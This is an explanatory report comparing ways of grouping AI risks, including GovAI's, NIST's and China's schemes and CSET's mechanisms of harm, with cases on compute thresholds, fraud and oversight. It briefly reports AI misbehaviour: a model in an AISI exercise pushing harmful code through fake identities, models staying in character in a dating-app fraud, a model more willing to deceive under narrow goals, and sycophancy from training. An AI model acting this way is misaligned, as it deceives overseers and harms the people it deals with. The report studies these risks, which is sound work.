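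A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let p be the model's probability of being right and k the number of points it loses for a wrong answer. A guess then has an expected score of p − (1 − p)k, and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing pays only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when it is more than t sure, the tester sets k at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, for 75% it is 3 and for 90% it is 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

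| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Suppose the hospital's chatbot is 80% sure that a patient is allergic to penicillin. Under ordinary scoring, or with a penalty of 3, it should state the allergy as a fact. With a penalty of 9, it should tell the doctor that the record is unclear. Kalai and colleagues would state the threshold in each question's instructions so that a model can adapt to it. They also want the change made in the main benchmarks, because an extra test for hallucination would have little effect while dozens of others reward guessing.

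This account supports GovAI's placement only in part, because this single entry on NIST's list involves data, algorithms and compute. The developer's choice of what to reward is a matter of algorithms, if the word is read broadly. But the 20% of birthdays that appear once are a feature of the data, as are the errors that a model copies from its training text. Kalai and colleagues also describe failures that come from the model itself. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while a related model that reasons step by step counted letters reliably. Some questions, such as the contents of an encrypted message, need more computation than any machine could perform.

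Other researchers also trace confabulation to several causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so post-training on their ratings can directly reward made-up answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. If the proof applies to practical systems, the realistic aim is to manage and disclose hallucination.

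Developers also cannot carry out the measure that Kalai and colleagues recommend on their own. They can change the scoring of their internal tests, but the people who run public benchmarks and leaderboards control how those are scored. Those people supply no data, algorithms or compute, so a reader who used the triad to find the responsible party would miss them.

### Counting and controlling compute

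Compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because it depends on physical machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model, and that one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Chips are physical, and very few companies can make advanced ones. Governments can count chips, subsidise them or restrict their export.

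Compute is also easy to estimate. A common rule is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the models in *Deep Ignorance*, that is 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. A developer can make this calculation before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

Lawmakers have used this property to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can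 designate a model below the threshold for other reasons, such as how many users it has.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish certain information about a model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Executive Order 14110, which led to NIST's list, used the same threshold for reports to the federal government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

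These thresholds use computation as a rough proxy for what a model can do, which works only as long as capable models need a lot of it. A disclosure from Anthropic in December 2026 gives a reason to doubt that they do. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, these include some models that advanced the frontier of what AI can do, and McCandlish added that people often overestimate the compute involved.

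backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training and calls it bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If a capable model needs less computing than expected, a developer could train it on machines that nobody is watching. A reply to the post observed that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

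The figure is a more serious problem for California's threshold than for Europe's, because a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is below California's and well above Europe's. McCandlish's statement doesn't give totals for individual models, so it is unclear how many would also fall below the European threshold. Lowering a threshold would cover more of the capable models but also more ordinary ones, and it would have to be lowered again as algorithms improved. If a new method needed a tenth of the computing for the same result, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would take 3 × 10²⁵ and be just as useful to a fraudster.

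One alternative is to measure the trained model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to pass a given level until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects data, algorithms and compute together, so developers can't use a better algorithm to get around a limit on loss as they can with a limit on compute. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the phase in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss much of what makes a model useful or dangerous.

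A second alternative is to count all of a company's compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every hour of chip time by purpose, such as research or serving customers. The log would be used to verify a slowdown in AI development. In their example, the share of compute used to make models more capable falls from 66% to 20%. This approach would cover many small training runs that a threshold for a single model misses. However, outsiders would have to trust or audit the company's labels, and Dean and Larsen describe ways a company could cheat in a supplement.

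### Causes, levers and use after training

The dispute over thresholds shows that compute relates to risk in two ways. It directly causes little harm beyond its use of electricity and water, so Environmental is a natural entry in its row. But a government that controls compute can also influence who trains the models behind almost every other entry, from weapons information to disinformation. A table that sorts risks by cause leaves out this second relation. A compute provider reading it might conclude that it is responsible only for its power supply, although it may be the only outside party that notices an unusually large training run.

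The triad also leaves out what happens after training. The benefits officer who approves whatever the software suggests is a case of Human-AI Configuration, which the table puts under algorithms. A developer could help by making the model indicate when its suggestions are uncertain. But the officer may have too many cases and too little time, which would call for a different workload or a second reader. Murray and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in their submission that Human-AI Configuration is too mixed to manage as one risk, since people's aversion to automation and a model's capacity for deception need different measures.

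The hospital has a similar difficulty. It supplies none of the inputs to its chatbot's training, but it does choose which records the chatbot can read when writing a summary, and an outdated record can cause even a good model to report a false allergy. Those records are data in the everyday sense but not training data, so nothing in the data row would lead a manager to check them. *Deep Ignorance* showed the same gap when models trained on filtered data answered correctly from a passage in the prompt. NIST's final definition of environmental harm also covers the operation of a model, so the table accounts for only part of that risk, even though its placement is the most secure.

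A deployer could fix some of this by reading the categories more broadly, with "data" covering whatever a system reads and "compute" covering whatever it runs on. That makes the grouping more complete but weakens the clear separation that made it attractive. The data row would then contain measures for the original developer, the law firm that fine-tunes the model and the clerk who updates a patient's file.

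### China's separation of model, data and system

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* goes further in this direction and adds categories for use. A national standards committee on cybersecurity published the first version in September 2024, and a revised version followed a year later. The framework is official guidance and doesn't bind companies by itself.

The 2024 version begins with risks inherent in the technology, which it divides into three groups:

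- Models and algorithms covers outputs that nobody can explain, bias, unreliable answers, theft and tampering.
- Data covers unlawful collection, poisoned or improper training material, careless annotation and leaks.
- Systems covers flaws and back doors in software, attacks on computing infrastructure, and interruptions to the supply of chips and tools.

The first two groups are close to GovAI's, and both schemes put unreliable answers in the same place. The main difference is that compute has no group of its own but is part of the system, along with the software and the supply chain. The framework therefore treats compute as something to protect from attack and shortage, while GovAI's table treats it as a source of environmental damage. Value Chain and Component Integration also fits better in this framework, because a system can include an unvetted component that isn't data.

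A separate part of the framework covers risks in the application of AI, such as false content, cyberattacks, crime and the manipulation of opinion. The 2025 revision added a further part for wider consequences, including effects on jobs. A benefits officer's over-reliance on AI or a fake news site therefore no longer has to be classified as a fault in an algorithm. But some risks appear more than once. The 2024 version, for example, lists discrimination both as a flaw in models and as a social effect of their use. This would make it harder for a manager to give each risk a single owner, but the two entries reflect different jobs, since a developer can test a model for bias but can't see how an employer uses its scores.

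The framework also pairs risks with measures, which GovAI's table doesn't do. For risks from data, it calls for secure handling of personal information and screening of training material. For risks from models, it calls for more explainable systems and secure development. It also gives separate guidance to developers, service providers and users. Many of the measures are broad. An engineer following the advice to improve explainability, for example, would still have to work out which method to use and when the result is good enough. But the measures give readers at least a general direction for addressing each risk.

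*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies a similar division to mitigations, sorting them into those that act on data, on the model, on the surrounding system and on the wider ecosystem. Each risk then doesn't have to be given a single source. Confabulation, for example, can be addressed at every level: better coverage of rare facts in the data, a model trained to admit doubt, a chatbot that shows the record behind each statement, and public benchmarks that penalise wrong answers. The hospital could act at the system level by asking its supplier to display the source of every allergy in a summary.

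## Grouping by who contributes to the harm

Even if the hospital's supplier displays the source of every allergy, a doctor still has to look at it. GovAI's third grouping sorts risks by the people and organisations whose actions could lead to harm, such as a fraudster, a hurried doctor or a firm that sells training data. Murray and colleagues propose three classes:

| Actors | Risks, with their numbers in the draft Profile |
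|---|---|
| Malicious actors using the model | CBRN Information (1); Information Integrity (7); Information Security (8); Intellectual Property (9); Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content (10) |
| Non-malicious actors using the model | Confabulation (2); Dangerous or Violent Recommendations (3); Data Privacy (4); Human-AI Configuration (6); Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization (11) |
| AI ecosystem actors | Environmental (5); Value Chain and Component Integration (12) |

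The claimed benefit of this grouping is that mitigating actions "can be clearly targeted at the actors contributing to the risk". Suppose a propagandist generates a false story about a council candidate, and a pupil copies a made-up date from a chatbot into an essay. Both got false text from the same model at the same lifecycle stage. A warning that the model makes mistakes might lead the pupil to check the date, but it won't affect the propagandist, who wants the story to be false. Closing accounts would help against the propagandist but would only deprive the pupil of a useful tool.

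*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET study of recorded incidents, gives some support to this. If investigators can identify someone who intended harm, they can design a specific measure against that person. Unintended harm is harder to prevent because its causes are harder to identify and the remedy usually has to involve more people.

Some of GovAI's placements fit only some examples of a risk. Data Privacy belongs with non-malicious users if an employee pastes a client's file into a chatbot, but not if a stranger types in a name to find out where someone lives. Intellectual Property belongs with malicious users if a counterfeiter copies a brand, but not if a designer asks for a logo and unknowingly gets one that resembles a trademark. A thief who copies a model's weights is malicious but isn't using the model. Murray and colleagues recommend separating weight theft from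 the rest of Information Security anyway, because they regard it as a missing safeguard rather than a risk.

### Who causes, suffers and can prevent the harm

"Actor" can mean the person who causes a harm, the person who suffers it or the person who can prevent it. These are often different people, as three of the earlier examples show:

| Event | Who causes it | Who suffers it | Who can prevent it |
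|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a model to write a convincing email from a bank | The fraudster | The bank's customer | The developer, by closing the account; the bank, by phoning before it makes a large transfer |
| A benefits officer approves a wrong refusal that software suggested | The officer, together with whoever built the software | The claimant | The agency, by giving the officer more time; the developer, by making the software show its doubts |
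| A data centre draws water from a dry region | The data centre's operator | Local residents | The developer that hires the data centre; the authority that grants its water permit |

GovAI's table groups risks by cause, but the submission covers only measures that developers and deployers can take, so the first row is in effect a list of tasks for them. A reader who confuses who causes a harm with who can act on it might conclude that a bank doesn't need to act against fraud because the bank isn't malicious.

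The people best placed to prevent a harm may not appear in the table. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to imitate several of his or her coworkers. The developer of the imitation software might have blocked this, but so might the worker's employer, by requiring a second person to confirm large payments through a separate channel. The paper argues that technical fixes aren't enough for this kind of fraud, because it exploits people's reasonable belief that a familiar face or voice is real. It suggests measures for potential victims, such as "prebunking", which teaches people about a form of manipulation before they encounter it.

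### Monitoring, bans and vetted access for malicious users

A company that runs a model on its own servers can scan customers' requests, look for accounts that seem linked, and close them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that since February 2024 the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour rather than judging each request separately, because many of these networks' requests, such as translating a text or building a website, look harmless on their own.

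A case from April 2026 shows why patterns matter. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an app studio based in China used Claude models to help build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The feed contained about three artificial personas for each real person. The studio hired the real people to reassure suspicious customers through video calls and other things that a language model couldn't do.

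The studio's standing instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. The fraud was in the advertising and the charges for messages, neither of which appeared in the conversations. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character. Anthropic closed the accounts and passed its findings to other developers, because the studio used their models for pictures and suggested replies. This kind of sharing can also start an investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp with exposing a group in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams.

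Bans often work only temporarily. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to its models. The operator returned within days and was soon using new identities. Developers of open models can't use bans.

Under vetted access, the developer gives its riskiest capabilities only to people whose identity and institution it has already verified, and keeps enough records to notice misuse later. Anthropic recommends this for advanced biology, where a request may help make a vaccine or a weapon and "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". Anthropic would still use automatic filters for the most dangerous material. The main drawback of vetted access is that it excludes honest people without the right credentials, such as a scientist at a small institute the developer doesn't know.

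It also gives private companies a lot of power. In WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, the computer scientist John Thickstun objected to companies making "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". Most of what the public knows about these measures comes from the companies that apply them. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so they can't show how much misuse it missed.

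### Design, testing and warnings for other users

People who don't want to cause harm will usually avoid it if they see it coming and have time to act, so the measures for them are meant to make problems visible early. Hoffmann describes a failure to do this in partly self-driving cars. US investigators found many crashes in which the car had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. Telling drivers to pay attention would have achieved little. The manufacturer would have had to design the handover around how quickly people react.

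In an older British case, a company that ran a compulsory English test for immigrants used voice-recognition software to find people who had sat it for someone else. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate high enough to cast doubt on the software itself. The company declared a test invalid only if two employees agreed, but they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. Hoffmann thinks the reviewers probably trusted the software too much, starting from its verdict and seldom moving far from it.

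The fault was obvious in the total but hard to see in any single recording. A manager can easily apply this lesson. If the benefits officer has accepted a thousand suggestions in a row, the agency should check a sample of them, even if the officer says they read each one carefully.

Testing can also reveal how innocent instructions lead to harm. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (February 2026) reported that in some of Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when instructed to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly. A shopkeeper could innocently write such an instruction, for instance by telling a sales agent to get the highest price, whatever it takes. The developer can train the model against this behaviour, and publishing the result gives the shopkeeper a reason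 to word the instruction differently.

Some users can't be expected to protect themselves. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists cases in which conversational systems posed risks to young people. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, logged these cases between August and October 2025. A distressed teenager is unlikely to check a chatbot's advice against another source, so the developer would have to test how the chatbot responds over long conversations and decide when it should direct the user to a person who can help.

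Warnings are easy to give, but they often don't work. Hoffmann reports that explaining a system's output, which should help people judge it, has sometimes made them rely on it more. People who know little about AI tend to trust it too much, while people who know more may distrust it so much that their decisions get worse. A user may also have good reasons to ignore a warning. The company behind NarxCare, a tool that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, stresses that doctors should treat the score only as information. But many US states require doctors to consult the tool before they prescribe, and in some the police can see its data without a warrant. Doctors who feared for their licences followed the scores closely, and some patients in severe pain had trouble getting their medicine.

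### Contracts and supplier checks for the ecosystem

Most people who use an AI product never deal with the firms that supplied its data, model or computing power. The firm that buys from those suppliers has more influence, because it can ask for evidence before it signs a contract and set conditions in it. The contract can name the model that will process customers' data, require notice before the supplier changes the model, and give the buyer a right to audit.

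An accusation in Anthropic's 2026 report shows what such a contract is for. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and kept at least some of the exchanges as training material. Some requests contained sensitive information. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it competes with Moonshot and says it was a victim itself, but it could observe the traffic directly.

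If the accusation is right, Moonshot's customers shared their data with a company they had never chosen. GovAI puts Data Privacy under non-malicious users, but these customers could have protected their confidential data only by not sending it. A contract that named the model would have given them a claim for damages and a right to see the supplier's logs, though it wouldn't have stopped a supplier that was willing to break it. Large firms can negotiate such terms, but a small shop normally has to accept what the supplier offers.

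Checks are also harder when several suppliers are involved, since each can blame another. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists accountability that is "fragmented across the value chain" among its main findings, along with poor documentation of deployed systems. Better documentation would also improve accountability, because a buyer can't hold the right supplier to account without a record of who provided what. The same approach works for environmental damage, since a developer can ask each data centre how much water and electricity it uses and choose between them accordingly.

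### CSET's six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann also divides harm by intent, but starts from incidents rather than from a list of risks. Hoffmann looked for recurring patterns in how harm came about in more than 200 cases that CSET had already classified from the AI Incident Database, then tested the resulting categories on a random sample of 200 incidents. Three of the six mechanisms of harm are intentional.

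| Mechanism | Who intends harm | Example | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer, and usually the user | Online marketplaces allegedly rigged their search results to favour their own brands | Prohibit unacceptable uses; for accepted ones, such as defence, set clear rules and independent oversight |
| AI misuse | The user | Members of an online forum cloned celebrities' voices for hateful recordings | Limit outputs; restrict access to the most capable models; red-team |
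| Attacks on AI systems | The attacker | Researchers showed that ChatGPT could leak personal details from its training data | Assume that parts of the system will fail; never rest an important decision on one input |
| AI failures | Nobody | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculated how much home care disabled people should get | Test before use; let people complain to a human reviewer |
| Failures of human oversight | Nobody | Reviewers accepted the faulty results of the English-test software | Design for human attention and reaction times |
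| Integration harm | Nobody | Starbucks' scheduling software saved money but left staff with unpredictable hours | Assess the effects beforehand with the people affected |

The first row fills a gap in GovAI's table. GovAI describes malicious actors as people "using the model", so its table has no obvious place for a company that deliberately builds a harmful product, such as an app for making sexual deepfakes. Account bans don't help when the company that would impose them is causing the harm, and Hoffmann looks to legal prohibition instead.

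Integration harm is also easy to miss in GovAI's scheme. The Starbucks software did what it was built to do, and the staff it harmed weren't really its users. The harm came from the company's choice to put labour costs ahead of regular hours. Hoffmann's point that a system can cause harm without malfunction or misuse matters to deployers, because a hospital or coffee chain may test its software thoroughly without asking how it will affect people's work. Many of the incidents also involved simple systems built for one purpose, which a compute threshold would never catch.

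Earlier work on malicious use describes milder misuse than recent reports do. Marchal and colleagues studied 191 media reports from January 2023 to March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people used a model's ordinary functions, such as imitating a voice, rather than attacking the model. Most of these uses required little technical skill. The reports described only two attacks on models outside research and testing, one to stop developers from training on copyrighted pictures and one to provide an uncensored chatbot.

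Grouping attackers by skill is now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's cases from 2026 include spies and extortionists whose AI agents carried out much of an attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reveals who is behind it, because a lone criminal can now run a campaign that until recently required a skilled team. A developer that planned separate measures for amateurs and for governments would have to reconsider that plan.

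### Hidden intent and identical requests

This approach is hard to apply because developers usually can't see what a user intends. Even in hindsight, there was too little information in 48 of Hoffmann's 200 sampled incidents to tell whether someone had misused an existing model or built one to do harm. Capable offenders also take care to look innocent. Anthropic treats openly malicious requests as a sign that the person isn't very sophisticated.

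Sometimes users also don't know that they are contributing to harm. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If such a researcher used a chatbot today, even a perfect test of intent would detect no intent to cause harm.

A malicious user and an ordinary one can send the same request. A fraudster and an accountant who each want a polite email about a late payment need much the same text. Hoffmann calls this a trade-off between misuse and use, because a filter strict enough to block all phishing emails would also block many normal ones.

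These objections are serious for anyone judging individual users, but less so for planning. A developer can expect some customers to be fraudsters without knowing which ones, and can prepare measures for both fraud and honest mistakes. It then has to decide how to treat people whose purpose is unclear. It can monitor an account's activity over weeks, as OpenAI does, ask for proof of identity, or use safeguards that work whatever the user intends. Two such safeguards are the filtered training data in *Deep Ignorance* and the bank's phone call.

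Conduct that falls between the two classes is a harder problem. Marchal and colleagues found uses that were neither openly malicious nor against a provider's rules but were still troubling. Some political campaigners cloned their own voices to address voters in languages they may not have spoken, without disclosing that they had used AI. Two activist groups recreated the voices of people killed in school shootings to urge the US Congress to act on guns. Calling these people malicious seems wrong. A clearer interface wouldn't have changed what they did, but a rule requiring campaigns to disclose AI-generated material might have.

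Hoffmann accepts that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and counts unclear cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This is reasonable for classifying incidents, but it benefits companies that ignored an obvious danger. A manager who uses the categories to choose measures could treat recklessness separately, since penalties can deter a reckless company but do little to prevent a mistake nobody could have foreseen.

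### Harm from incentives and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe made a deeper criticism in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), five years before GovAI's submission, when Dafoe was GovAI's director. At the time, people commonly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the system or the system that failed. They added a third, structural perspective on how technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives shape the technology. The International AI Safety Report later used a similar division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

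Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that a car that braked too often would look bad beside competitors' cars, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

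Filing this case under ecosystem actors and blaming the engineers would overlook the pressures on them. If one engineer had refused to switch off emergency braking, the same pressures would have acted on whoever took over the job. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. A law requiring every company to keep emergency braking on during tests would reduce the pressure, because no company would look worse than its competitors for obeying it. Such a rule is harder to establish between countries, since no authority can impose it on all of them.

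The structural view can leave nobody responsible. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, but "structural" suggested to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Uber's managers chose to pressure their engineers, and a regulator could hold the managers liable for that while also changing the rules for everyone.

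GovAI leaves some room for structural causes. Murray and colleagues mention races between companies as a common risk driver that would go in a separate list. That is sensible, because a race makes most of the twelve risks worse and would otherwise have to be repeated across the table. But a company that reads only the actor table will see no entry for its own deadlines and bonuses, which it could change.

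### The model as an actor

GovAI's three classes all consist of people and organisations. In its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (1 June 2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, asked NIST to add a separate category for misalignment, a risk that doesn't fit any of these classes. Misalignment means that a system's objectives or behaviour don't match what people intend. For example, a model may tell users what they want to hear because training rewarded answers that people liked.

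The draft Profile mentioned misaligned goals under Human-AI Configuration. MIRI argued that they didn't belong there. Over-reliance and emotional attachment come from how people respond to a system, and can occur with quite simple software. Misalignment can arise without any such interaction, because developers can't steer a system precisely or understand how it works. NIST later took deceptive behaviour out of Human-AI Configuration but didn't add a category for misalignment, so the final list has no clear place for misalignment.

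In July 2026, during a security exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model tried to get harmful code into an outside software project and used fake identities to press for the code's approval, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The testers had given the model internet access and switched off some safeguards, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

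Under GovAI's table, this would have to count as a risk from non-malicious users, and the obvious measures would be clearer instructions and better test design. Those would help, but they wouldn't address why a model resorts to deception when a task is difficult. To address that, MIRI wanted developers to test powerful systems as if the systems were working against their safeguards, check that human operators understand what a system is doing, and bring in independent auditors. If a system could cause large-scale harm, its developer would have to show that it was safe before continuing.

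At least one large developer already assesses this risk separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a chapter on sabotage by its own models, and Axios reported that the company considered the risk of harmful actions taken largely by models themselves to be low but not negligible.

Adding the model to the table could let a company blame the model for what the company's own training produced. The distinction between causing and preventing harm deals with this, because a model can be listed as the cause but can't be a risk owner, sign a contract or pay damages. The model's entry would therefore need a named person beside it, normally at the developer, or at the deployer if the problem lies in the access the deployer gave the model.

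## Combining groupings or sorting on another basis

If a model deceives its testers, its developer needs a named person responsible for the problem and a date by which someone checks for it. The actor grouping helps identify the person, and the lifecycle grouping helps set the date. Murray and colleagues didn't expect any one grouping to serve every purpose, and they advised NIST to publish several. Other commenters wanted to replace all three groupings with categories based on the qualities of a good system or the harm people suffer.

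### One list with several labels

The simplest way to combine groupings is to keep one list of risks and give each risk a label from every grouping, as in a spreadsheet with one column per grouping. A release manager can then filter the list by stage, a fraud team by actor and a data-centre company by input. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published work, similarly groups its risks by both cause and subject.

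A company can learn more from a risk's labels together than from any one of them. In GovAI's tables, Data Privacy, Intellectual Property, and Value Chain and Component Integration all belong to the design stage and to the data input, so only the actor label separates them. From that label, a company can see that privacy risk involves its own users' habits, intellectual property risk involves counterfeiters, and value chain risk involves its suppliers. But adding labels doesn't always separate risks that need different responses. Confabulation and Dangerous or Violent Recommendations have identical labels in all three tables, although a developer would reduce invented facts by changing how it scores guesses, and harmful advice by testing long conversations with distressed users.

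A draft NIST taxonomy (2026) groups attacks on AI systems by type of machine learning, by lifecycle stage, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An engineer who protects training data could look up attacks at the training stage, then set aside those that need more inside knowledge than an outsider is likely to have. These groupings work well together because every entry is an attack and so has an attacker. If someone applied the same scheme to the Profile's twelve risks, several categories would be blank for a risk such as environmental damage, which has no attacker.

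Labels also take work to maintain. Three groupings of twelve risks need at least 36 labels, and each is a judgement that can go out of date. When NIST extended environmental harm from training a model to operating one, the stage label in GovAI's table became incomplete and someone had to check the other two. Frequent model updates would require more such checks. A large developer can pay people to do this, but a small firm will probably stop updating the labels, and its staff may go on trusting them.

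A more serious danger is that nobody takes responsibility for a risk. Suppose a bank's release team finds Information Security under deployment, while its fraud team finds it under malicious actors. Each team may leave it to the other. Murray and colleagues wanted less overlap between risks for this reason, but using several groupings creates a new kind of overlap, because it shows the same risk to several teams by design. The bank can avoid the problem by assigning an owner to each risk instead of each label, so that one named person is responsible for Information Security, whichever filter a colleague used to find it.

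This works only inside one organisation, because a shared set of labels doesn't determine which company should act if the companies haven't agreed on it. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, two years after SIIA complained that the draft Profile left responsibilities unassigned. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

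### What NIST did in July 2024

The final Profile keeps NIST's flat alphabetical list of risks instead of grouping them, and introduces the list with four dimensions along which risks can vary. The table below applies these dimensions to the false allergy in the hospital's summary.

| Dimension | Possible positions, according to NIST | The false allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle stage | Design, development, deployment, operation, decommissioning | Operation, when the chatbot writes the summary |
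| Scope | A model or system; a particular application; the wider ecosystem | Application, if only this hospital's records confuse the model |
| Source | The model's design, training or operation; its inputs or outputs; human behaviour; interaction between a person and the system | Input, if the record is out of date; interaction, if the doctor trusts the summary too much |
| Time scale | Abrupt or extended | Abrupt, if the patient needs the drug that day |

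NIST's lifecycle stage category matches GovAI's first grouping but adds a separate stage for retiring a system. Its source category covers much of what GovAI divided between the AI triad (data, algorithms and compute) and the actors. GovAI's groupings don't include scope, which directly affects mitigation because, as NIST notes, measures for a single model may differ from those for a particular use or for the ecosystem.

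NIST's example of an ecosystem risk is an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and so fail in the same way. When one hospital's chatbot misreads an abbreviation, doctors there may notice and correct the error. But if every hospital in a region uses the same model, the error can occur in all of them at once. No hospital can see that pattern from its own records, so the developer or a health regulator would have to look for it.

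NIST didn't place the twelve risks along the four dimensions, reasoning that a risk's position depends on the particular model and its use, including how much access outsiders have to the model. The false allergy supports this, because it has two possible sources. But every organisation then has to sort the risks itself, which is hardest for small ones.

The only worked grouping is in a footnote, where NIST offers it as "one possible way" to go further:

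| Class | Risks |
|---|---|
| Technical or model risks (malfunction) | Data Privacy; Confabulation; Harmful Bias and Homogenization; Dangerous or Violent Recommendations; Value Chain and Component Integration |
| Misuse by humans (malicious use) | Data Privacy; CBRN Information or Capabilities; Information Security; Information Integrity; Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content; Human-AI Configuration |
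| Ecosystem or societal risks (systemic) | Data Privacy; Environmental; Intellectual Property |

Data Privacy is in all three classes, and NIST's description of the risk suggests why. A model may repeat personal details it memorised from its training data, which is a malfunction. Someone may deliberately extract those details, or use a model to work out a person's identity from scattered sources, which is misuse. And most developers don't disclose where their data came from, so members of the public can't find out whether a company trained a model on their information.

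NIST in effect conceded that Data Privacy is too broad to sort when it listed the risk three times. A privacy officer who looks it up learns only that every class applies. The risk covers three problems that need different measures: removing personal details from training data, detecting attempts to extract them, and requiring developers to disclose their sources. If NIST had split Data Privacy into these problems, as Murray and colleagues advised for mixed risks, each could have had one class and one owner.

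Other risks cross the boundaries too. NIST acknowledged this in the same footnote but didn't list any of them twice. The footnote lists Information Integrity only under misuse, although NIST's description of that risk includes false content that a model made up and people spread by accident. It also lists Human-AI Configuration under misuse, although NIST had removed deliberate misuse from that risk's definition. One risk still has its name from the draft, Dangerous or Violent Recommendations. NIST apparently didn't check the footnote against its final definitions, so an organisation should review the placements before copying them.

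### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

NIST derived the three classes partly from the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a review of the evidence that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The series now has the title *International AI Safety Report*. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use the same three classes, with these contents:

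- Malicious use covers generated content in crimes such as fraud and blackmail, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks.
- Malfunctions covers unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks covers effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

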